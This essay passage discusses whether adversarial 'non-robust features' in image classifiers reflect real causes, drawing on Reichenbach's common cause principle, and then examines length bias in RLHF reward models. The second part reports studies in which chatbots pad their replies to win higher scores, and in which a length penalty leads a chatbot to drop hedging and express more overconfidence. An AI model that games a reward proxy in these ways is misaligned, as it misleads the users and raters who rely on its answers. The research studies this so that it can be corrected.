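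They also say that networks trained on the "next class" pictures relied more on the fragile features than on the visible ones. That seems to depend on how the pictures are changed. Nakkiran also tried limiting how far any single colour value could move, instead of limiting the total change. His new network labelled 23.7 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly and gave 40.4 per cent of them the next class's name, so it relied more on the visible features.

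Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offered another explanation of how the new network learns. He trained a network briefly, had it label its own training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A second network, trained on these unaltered pictures with the wrong labels, labelled 49.7 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. Wallace concluded that wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of this.

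That answers the evaluator question well, since the second network gives weight to these features because the first one did. But it doesn't explain why the features work on pictures that neither network was trained on. Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying the first network's features wouldn't help unless those features were useful. They add that the labels in Nakkiran's pictures also agreed with his first network, yet his second network learned nothing useful from them. In a small example from Wallace, the labels were random and a second network still recovered 23 of the 32. But the first network had memorised those same 32 points, so the example doesn't show that an accidental pattern can work on new data.

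*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons and the features interfere with one another. Interference could explain why a network is easy to fool, but it would not by itself explain how a network trained on cats labelled "deer" learns to recognise deer.

Some of these features may mean something to people. Buckner describes a study by Elsayed and colleagues in which altered pictures misled people who saw them only briefly. In another, by Zhou and Firestone, people looked at adversarial pictures, many of them apparently nonsense, and guessed which label a computer had given each one. They did clearly better than chance on most of the pictures.

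### Cat, camera or chance

Suppose a faint pattern that no person can see is correlated with the label "cat". It might come from the animals, for instance a regularity in fur too fine for us to notice. It might come from how people made or collected the pictures, for instance if cat owners tend to use a certain kind of phone. Or it might be an accident of the sample.

When there are many features to choose from, it is easy to find one that matches the label by chance. In a sample of 10,000 pictures, a feature with no connection to the label will typically have a measured usefulness of about 0.01, positive or negative. If someone tries a million unrelated features, the strongest will reach about 0.05 by chance. In a fresh sample, it will drop to around 0.01 or less.

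Each of these origins predicts something different:

| Origin of the pattern | New pictures from the same collection | The same kinds of animals, other cameras and collectors | A dog photographed with the cat owners' phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animals | Still predicts the label | Still predicts the label | No cat pattern |
| The cameras or collectors | Still predicts the label | Stops predicting | Cat pattern |
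| Chance | Stops predicting | Stops predicting | No reason to expect either |

Ilyas and colleagues' results belong in the first column of predictions. Their test pictures were new to the networks but came from the same collections as the training pictures, so the results are strong evidence against chance but don't show whether the patterns come from animals or cameras. They also found that the same changes most often fooled the kinds of network that learned best from the altered pictures. This suggests that different networks find similar features, but every network could also find traces of the same phones if all the pictures contain them.

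Some predictive patterns come from an object's surroundings rather than from the object or the camera. Planes usually appear against a blue background, as Nakkiran mentions, and a network may use the blue to recognise them. The blue is there because people photograph planes in the sky, and it will mislead a network that has to recognise a plane in a hangar.

Random labelling errors can also make a network fragile without giving it a useful feature. Nakkiran generated pictures that were almost entirely black or white and gave a tenth of them the wrong label. A simple rule separates the two kinds perfectly, and still does when every pixel changes by up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. A network trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, could be fooled by changes of 0.01. When he stopped the training early, the network was robust. The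 first network was fragile because it had memorised the wrong labels, and there is no further reason why those particular pictures were mislabelled.

### Lens flares and migraines

Buckner thinks researchers have been too quick to sort these patterns into signal and noise. He adds a third category, artefacts, which can be useful for prediction without being features of the thing we want to know about. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows roughly where the light is and how bright it is, but its shape depends as much on the lens as on the light, and nobody standing in the scene would see it.

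His strangest example comes from his own experience. When he cycled through one German forest on sunny days, the flickering light gave him visual migraines, which he got nowhere else in Germany. The jagged shapes he saw therefore perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, even though they were not part of it.

Mathematical approximations can produce artefacts too. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot helps locate the jump but misrepresents the signal's height.

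Buckner suspects that a network's many processing steps also produce useful artefacts. If he is right, explaining why a feature predicts the label means describing both the pictures and the processing. Something in the world can still account for an artefact's success, just as a lens flare depends on the light that causes it.

A feature isn't necessarily an artefact because people can't perceive it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. These contrasts may matter a great deal when the birds choose mates. Buckner also admits that whether something is an artefact can depend on what we want it for, as when the director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares on purpose.

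Because of these difficulties, Buckner calls for a theory of the artefacts that networks produce, and suggests three ways to start. The first is to trace how each kind arises. For example, engineers found the processing step that caused checkerboard patterns in some computer-generated images, and could then reduce the patterns. The second is to see whether the same feature appears with very different methods. This is weaker evidence than it sounds until we know which parts of the method to vary, since two networks may share the step that creates the artefact.

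The third is to intervene. Medicine might have stopped Buckner's migraines, but it would not have changed the forest. By contrast, if biologists could alter a pattern that a network had found in proteins, and the proteins then folded differently in the way the biologists expected, the pattern would probably not be an artefact. Buckner doesn't require intervention, because some sciences can't intervene. For photographs, it is the most practical of the three, because anyone with two phones could start by photographing a cat and a dog with each.

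### Must a correlation have a cause?

The search for an origin assumes that a correlation which lasts has an explanation. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach put a version of this assumption into exact form in a book that came out in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out as follows. Suppose A and B happen together more often than they would if they were independent, so that P(A and B) > P(A)P(B). Then A causes B, or B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both and meets four conditions:

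- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C)P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C)P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The first two conditions say that C and its absence both screen A off from B. The other two say that C makes each of them more likely. Together they imply the correlation, because they give

P(A and B) − P(A)P(B) = P(C)P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]

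In the thousand days of weather, C is a drop in pressure and the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.65, or about 0.088. That is exactly how much more often a falling barometer and a storm occurred together than they would have by chance.

With photographs, A is the faint pattern and B is a person's decision to label the picture "cat". If the pattern comes from fur, the common cause is the cat, which affects both the pixels and the person's choice of label. If the correlation was an accident of the sample, there is no difference in the probabilities and the principle does not apply.

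Elliott Sober's best-known objection is that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the past few centuries. Suppose both rose every year for 200 years, and call each one "high" in the years when it was above its median. Both are then high in the same hundred years, so they are high together half the time, whereas they would be high together a quarter of the time if they were independent. Yet the two increases seem to have no common cause.

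One reply is that the principle is about probabilities, and Sober's figures don't measure any. We can estimate a probability from repeated draws only if the draws are independent, and Sober's yearly figures aren't, because if the water is high this year, it will probably be high next year.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply may exclude too much. In one of Reichenbach's own examples, the two lead actors of a touring theatre company tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants and sometimes share bad food. But illnesses can last for days, so successive nights aren't independent either. One way to separate the cases is to compare changes. The actors' illnesses should still tend to begin together, but an unusually sharp rise in the price of bread should not help predict the water level in Venice that year.

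Sober's problem can easily arise in a collection of pictures. Suppose someone downloads cat pictures one year and dog pictures the next, and in between the website changes how it compresses images. The traces of compression will predict the label perfectly, even on held-out pictures, because those come from the same two years. They predict it because the collector's timetable happened to line up with the website's, although neither timetable depended on anything about the animals.

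Van Fraassen's objection uses an example from physics, which *The Principle of Common Cause and Indeterminism* (San Pedro and Suárez, 2008) describes. A particle hits an atom, which then emits two new particles. They leave at one of two pairs of matching angles, with equal probability. Because momentum is conserved, the direction of one always fixes the direction of the other. The collision is obviously a common cause. But if nothing determines in advance which pair of angles it will be, the collision doesn't screen one particle off from the other. Given the collision, each particle has a probability of ½ of taking its angle in the first pair, and the probability that both do is also ½, not the ¼ that screening off would require.

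If two events always occur together and a cause gives each of them probability r, the probability that both occur is also r. For the cause to screen them off from each other, r would have to equal r², which is true only of 0 and 1. Anyone who insists on a common cause that screens off must therefore believe that some hidden fact determined the angles beforehand. Van Fraassen, who approved of Newton's refusal to invent a cause for gravity, rejects an unlimited demand for explanation partly because it would require physicists to believe in such hidden facts even when their theories work without them.

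San Pedro and Suárez reply that Reichenbach made two claims, that there is a common cause and that it screens off the correlation. The atom is a counterexample only to the second, and they think Van Fraassen gives up the first unnecessarily. But they assume the first claim in their paper without defending it, so Van Fraassen could still ask why every correlation must have a cause.

Someone who agrees with him about atoms can still expect an explanation for a pattern in photographs of cats, because the likely explanations don't require a hidden fact beneath quantum physics. If the pattern keeps predicting the label in thousands of new pictures, the reasons are probably ordinary, such as the cats' fur, the phones that took the pictures, or the habits of the people who collected them.

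### "That is how the data are"

When someone asks why a network gives weight to a faint pattern, "that is how the data are" is often a good answer. The pattern helped predict the label in the training pictures, and ordinary training reinforces any pattern that does. Whether the answer is complete depends on what we are comparing. The data may well explain why the network uses this pattern rather than one it ignores. But if we ask why the ordinary network uses it and the robust network doesn't, the answer lies in how they were trained, because both learned from the same pictures.

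Ilyas and colleagues also made the opposite comparison. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 pictures to keep mainly the features that a robust network uses, and trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network got 48.2 per cent of pictures right against changes half the usual size, while a network trained on the original pictures got 4.5 per cent. Both networks were trained in the same way, so the difference came from the data.

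The answer is enough for the world question only if the correlation was an accident. Suppose a pattern matched the labels in one sample of 10,000 pictures and failed in the next. We can explain why some pattern was likely to match, because there were so many patterns. We could even trace how each picture came to have this one. But there would be no common reason why it appeared more often in the cat pictures, so there would be no further answer to find.

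If the pattern keeps working, saying "that is how the data are" only repeats what we wanted to explain. It is also a poor reason to expect the pattern to work next year, as Buckner's discussion of Nelson Goodman helps to show. Goodman coined "grue" for things that are green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the record fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". Goodman thought we prefer "green" because we have always used it. Quine added that evolution gave our ancestors a sense of similarity that helped them survive. But evolution did not prepare anyone to judge faint patterns in pixels, and a network has no such history.

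If every cat photo in a collection was taken with the same model of phone, and every other photo with a different model, a pattern from the fur and a pattern from the phone could predict the label equally well in every picture. The data would give no reason to trust one pattern more than the other. Their predictions would differ only when someone photographed a cat with a different phone or a dog with the original one.

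## Answer length in models that score chatbot replies

The label on a photograph records what somebody saw, and anyone can check it against the animal. Companies that train chatbots also use labels that record what somebody preferred. They show a person two replies to the same question, a and b, and note which one the person chooses. They then fit a reward model, a learned evaluator that gives each reply a score r, so that

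P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It is the logistic regression from the Othello example, with the difference between two scores in place of a single score. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to the score of every reply to a question does not change the predictions.

Suppose each extra word adds 0.002 to the score. If two replies are otherwise equally good and one is 100 words longer, its score is 0.2 higher. Since σ(0.2) is about 0.55, the longer reply has a 55 per cent chance of being chosen, rather than 50 per cent. With 500 extra words, the chance is 73 per cent.

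This small advantage matters because, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. They usually also penalize it for drifting too far from how it wrote before this training. A chatbot can add words to almost any reply, so it can gain this advantage almost every time.

### Slight preferences and strong correlations

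Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical website. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies. It was instructed to be unhelpful, or something similar, when writing one of them, and the other counted as preferred.

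| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model predicted the preference | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing the data for length | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The correlations compare eight replies to the same question. They measure how closely the score follows length, not how much each word adds, so a model that had learned nothing except a slight preference for longer replies would give scores that correlated perfectly with length. WebGPT's correlation can therefore be as high as 0.72 even though people chose the longer answer only 55.7 per cent of the time. If every pair had differed by 100 words and length had been the only feature, that percentage would give a weight of about 0.0023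 per word, close to the invented figure above.

Singhal and colleagues found that, during training, the models had little confidence about most pairs of replies, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer reply. So the raters' choices explain why length got a positive weight, but the score follows length so closely partly because the models learned little else.

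When Singhal and colleagues trained a chatbot with the WebGPT reward model, its average reply grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). Its average score rose too, but among replies of similar length only 2 per cent of the gain remained. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored replies only on how close they were to a target length. The chatbot trained with this formula beat the original in 56 per cent of comparisons, compared with 58 per cent for the one trained with the reward model.

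Language models judged these comparisons in place of people, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may themselves favour longer replies. That preference can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight replies from the original chatbot gave longer replies than training with the formula did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48 per cent of the time.

Balancing the data meant discarding pairs until, for each difference in length, the preferred reply was the shorter one as often as the longer one. For WebGPT this removed the correlation but left the reward model barely better than guessing. The Stack data had more for a model to learn. A chatbot trained with the balanced Stack data wrote replies averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the ordinary version, and its replies won 57 per cent of comparisons between the two.

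### Newer models and their corrections

Since then, some reward models have developed the opposite bias, against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a wordier version of the correct one, about 477. A model unaffected by length should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often in both versions. The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct solution was short, but usually chose it when it was long. Several newer models chose the wrong solution more often when the correct one was long than when it was short. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

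The overall effect now looks much weaker than in 2023. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 replies to the same question, the absolute correlation between score and length averaged 0.10 for general requests and 0.076 for mathematics. The drop from 0.55 or more is large, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the earlier study used different questions and chatbots.

Still, changing the replies in an experiment can reveal an effect that such averages hide. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model lengthen replies while changing as little else as possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that scoring models preferred the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time.

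Developers have tried many corrections. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists balanced data, penalties for length, and a method that splits the score into a part for quality and a part for length and then discards the second. Fein and colleagues instead change the numbers that a reward model computes internally just before it gives a score. They average these numbers over long correct solutions and over short ones, and take the difference as a direction p that represents length. For a new reply with internal numbers h, they remove the part that lies along p:

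h′ = h − (p·h)p

The length correction cut the average correlation between length and score among replies to the same question from 0.10 to 0.04 on general requests, and from 0.076 to 0.007 on mathematics. The accuracy of the highest-scoring mathematics solution out of 64 rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, so removing the effect of length did little to improve the chosen answers.

Correcting for length can also create another problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot with a reward model and subtracted points for every token it wrote. With the largest penalty, the average reply shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the chatbot also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

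One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words. A length penalty encourages a chatbot to drop phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", and reward models already give lower scores to answers that contain them. In Fein and colleagues' tests, adding such a phrase to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average.

Whether a correction seems to work can also depend on which replies people compare. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that reduced the average correlation between length and score across replies to all questions from 0.316 to 0.037. Among replies to the same question, however, the four newest reward models favoured shorter replies after the correction, and three of them had a stronger correlation than before. Comparing replies to the same question matters more for training, because a chatbot can choose its reply but not the question.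 Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on corrections, and none reported enough to show that its correction had removed one bias without strengthening another.

### Why the longer reply won

The reward models of 2023 favoured length because the longer reply was more often the preferred one. We can then ask why people preferred longer replies, except in RLCD, where no person chose between them. There, the preferred reply was longer 63.1 per cent of the time because of how a language model writes when someone asks it to be more or less helpful.

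The choice of replies can have a similar effect when people do the judging. If the more accurate of two chatbots also writes more, raters may choose its replies for their accuracy, and longer replies will tend to win. The choice of replies can also weaken the link between length and winning. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compares human and machine judges in several languages, both slightly favoured longer replies, but less so when one reply was more than 100 words longer. The paper suggests this is because the longest replies contained gibberish.

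Another possibility is that longer replies say more. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a linear model of preferences in which "is longer and more detailed" has one of the largest positive weights. Because that feature combines length and detail, its weight can't show which of them people liked. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour detailed replies, and so questions whether to aim for zero correlation between reward and length.

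To separate the effect of length from that of content, researchers have to change one without the other. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports such an experiment with language models as judges. In 50 pairs of replies, one was a padded version of the other with no new facts. In another 25, one was a full answer and the other was the same answer cut to about 40 per cent of its length. Three of the judges favoured the padded replies, and they also chose the full answer over the cut one in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. Length and content both seem to have influenced these three judges.

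Language models' preference for longer replies is an uncertain guide to people's, because studies disagree on which is stronger. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) found that removing the estimated effect of length from machine judges' verdicts brings them closer to the rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. This suggests that length influences the machine judges more than it does the voters. *PARIKSHA*, however, found that people were slightly more inclined than machine judges towards longer replies.

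For length and each of four other features, including jargon and vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues also had three people judge each of 100 rewritten pairs. On average across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the reply with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36). These averages don't show that people disliked length in particular. The rewriting also sometimes changed the content. In the paper's example, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day.

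*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that length alone can impress people. In one experiment, 179 people estimated the chance that a chatbot's answer was right. Some saw the answer with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with only a phrase expressing how sure the chatbot was. For one of the chatbots, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident in the answer with a short explanation than with none, and most confident with a long one.

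Long explanations made people trust the answers more but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, a person's estimates would favour the right one about 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with none. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Participants in that experiment did not have to choose between two replies, and most knew too little about the topics to check an explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters saw both versions side by side and had to write down why they preferred one, which may have made padding easier to notice. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the length of a chatbot's answers did not predict how much they persuaded people. But the experiment itself lengthened the answers by only 21 words, and it also changed other things about them.

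Raters may also have favoured longer replies because of their instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) includes a scale from "succinct" to "verbose" that depends on what the user asked for. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, and adding an explanation makes it verbose. The scale does not separate padding from content, since both repetition and rich detail can make a reply verbose. Researchers could measure the effect of instructions by giving the same pairs of replies to two groups of raters and telling only one group to reward detail.

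### What moved the rater and what favours the reply

In chess, the chain of why-questions ended at the rules, which determine who has won regardless of anyone's opinion. The outcome a reward model predicts is a person's judgement, which may be good or bad. Someone who asks "Why did she prefer this reply?" may therefore want to know what caused her choice, or what good reason there was for it. Lipton's "Why P?" had a similar double meaning, but it was about beliefs.

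Suppose somebody asks a chatbot which bus goes to the airport, and it can give three replies:

- The number 12.
- The number 12, but it doesn't run on Sundays.
- The number 12. Travelling to an airport can be stressful, so it is always wise to plan your journey carefully and leave plenty of time.

A rater who prefers the second reply to the first may say that it is more complete. If the bus really doesn't run on Sundays, that reason can end the chain of why-questions, because the second reply includes something a person going to the airport may need and the first leaves it out. Anyone who knows what the question was for already knows why it matters which days the bus runs.

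A rater may prefer the third reply to the first because the third looks thorough, and that may be a good causal explanation. Long replies perhaps look thorough because people who know a lot about a subject usually have more to say about it. But no explanation of this kind will show that the third reply is better, because a reply can look thorough and contain nothing useful.

How thorough a reply looks can be useful evidence of its quality, so a rater in a hurry can reasonably go by it, even though she may pick the worse reply. Once she has checked what information each reply contains, looking thorough gives her no further reason to think one is better.

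A rater can also give a good reason that played no part in her choice. Suppose she prefers the second reply to the first and says it is more complete, but she would have chosen any reply of that length. The second reply is more complete, and that is a good reason to prefer it, but it isn't why she did. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason.

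The notes that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected therefore record the reasons raters gave, which may not be what caused their preferences. Testing this would require changing the replies. If the rater still prefers the second reply after someone replaces the warning about Sundays with padding of the same length, completeness probably wasn't the cause.

### Preference as the target

Some people would say that asking for good reasons behind a preference is a mistake. A reward model is meant to predict what people prefer, so if they prefer longer replies, length deserves the weight the model gives it, and the preference needs no further justification. This view is quite convincing for some requests. A person who asks for a joke and likes the longer one doesn't have to defend her taste. Developers who accept this view also avoid deciding for other people what they ought to like.

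By Bharadwaj and colleagues' measure, an ideal reward model chooses the longer version of a reply about as often as people do, rather than half the time. If people do prefer longer replies, a model that ignored length would be biased.

Fein and colleagues judge models by whether length makes them prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. If raters were impressed by long, wrong solutions, a model that copied their judgments exactly would have no bias relative to those raters, but it would have a serious bias by Fein and colleagues' standard.

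A correlation with length is not enough to show a bias. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found higher scores for longer replies among 4,000 from one chatbot, and rightly objects that length alone should not decide how helpful a reply is. But the longer replies may have been more helpful for other reasons. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) acknowledges this possibility. It reports that the language model GPT-4 nearly always chose the longer answer when the difference in length was large, but adds that the longer answers may have been better. It then uses human judgements as the baseline, which can show whether GPT-4 is biased only if people's choices are the right standard.

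One objection to this view is that raters' choices are only a proxy for the quality developers want. Medical advice is the clearest case. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which compares replies to clinical cases, the preferred replies were usually longer and tended to do worse on the measures most important for safety. This held for both short and long case descriptions.

The reasons raters give also support the objection. A rater who says a reply "is more complete" is making a claim about the reply, and that claim can be false. If she discovers that the second paragraph only repeats the first, she will normally change her mind, which makes little sense if her preference was the whole standard. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Raters who give reasons like completeness take the first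 view of their own choices, that they prefer a reply because it is better.

A defender of preference could say that the choices that matter are the ones people would make if they had time to read carefully and check the facts. This gives the right answer in the medical case, since an informed patient would presumably choose the safer advice. But it gives up much of the original view, because the choices in the data are then only evidence of what informed people would choose. And the natural explanation of why informed people would choose that advice is that it is safer. The defence works better for jokes, since the only thing to say in favour of a joke may be that people who have heard it properly find it funny.

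Even if preference is the target, it matters whose preference it is. The raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study of length earned a dollar for a task of three or four minutes, and they judged replies to other people's questions. A person who needs to catch the bus may have less patience than these raters for advice about planning her journey.

One difficulty with the objection is that somebody has to define quality. A mathematical answer can be checked, but for most requests the alternative to asking raters which reply they prefer is to ask other people to score replies for accuracy, safety or completeness. Those scores are also judgements, and one can ask for the reasons behind them. They are still an improvement if the judges' criteria are clear, because others can then check whether the replies meet them.

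Lamparth and colleagues explain that many different reward functions can fit the same recorded preferences, and that collecting more preferences of the same kind may not help. If the longer reply is also the more complete one in every pair, a reward model can't learn which property mattered. Developers could add pairs in which the shorter reply is more complete. For the airport question, they could also record whether the passenger caught her bus, though the model would then be predicting an outcome rather than a preference.
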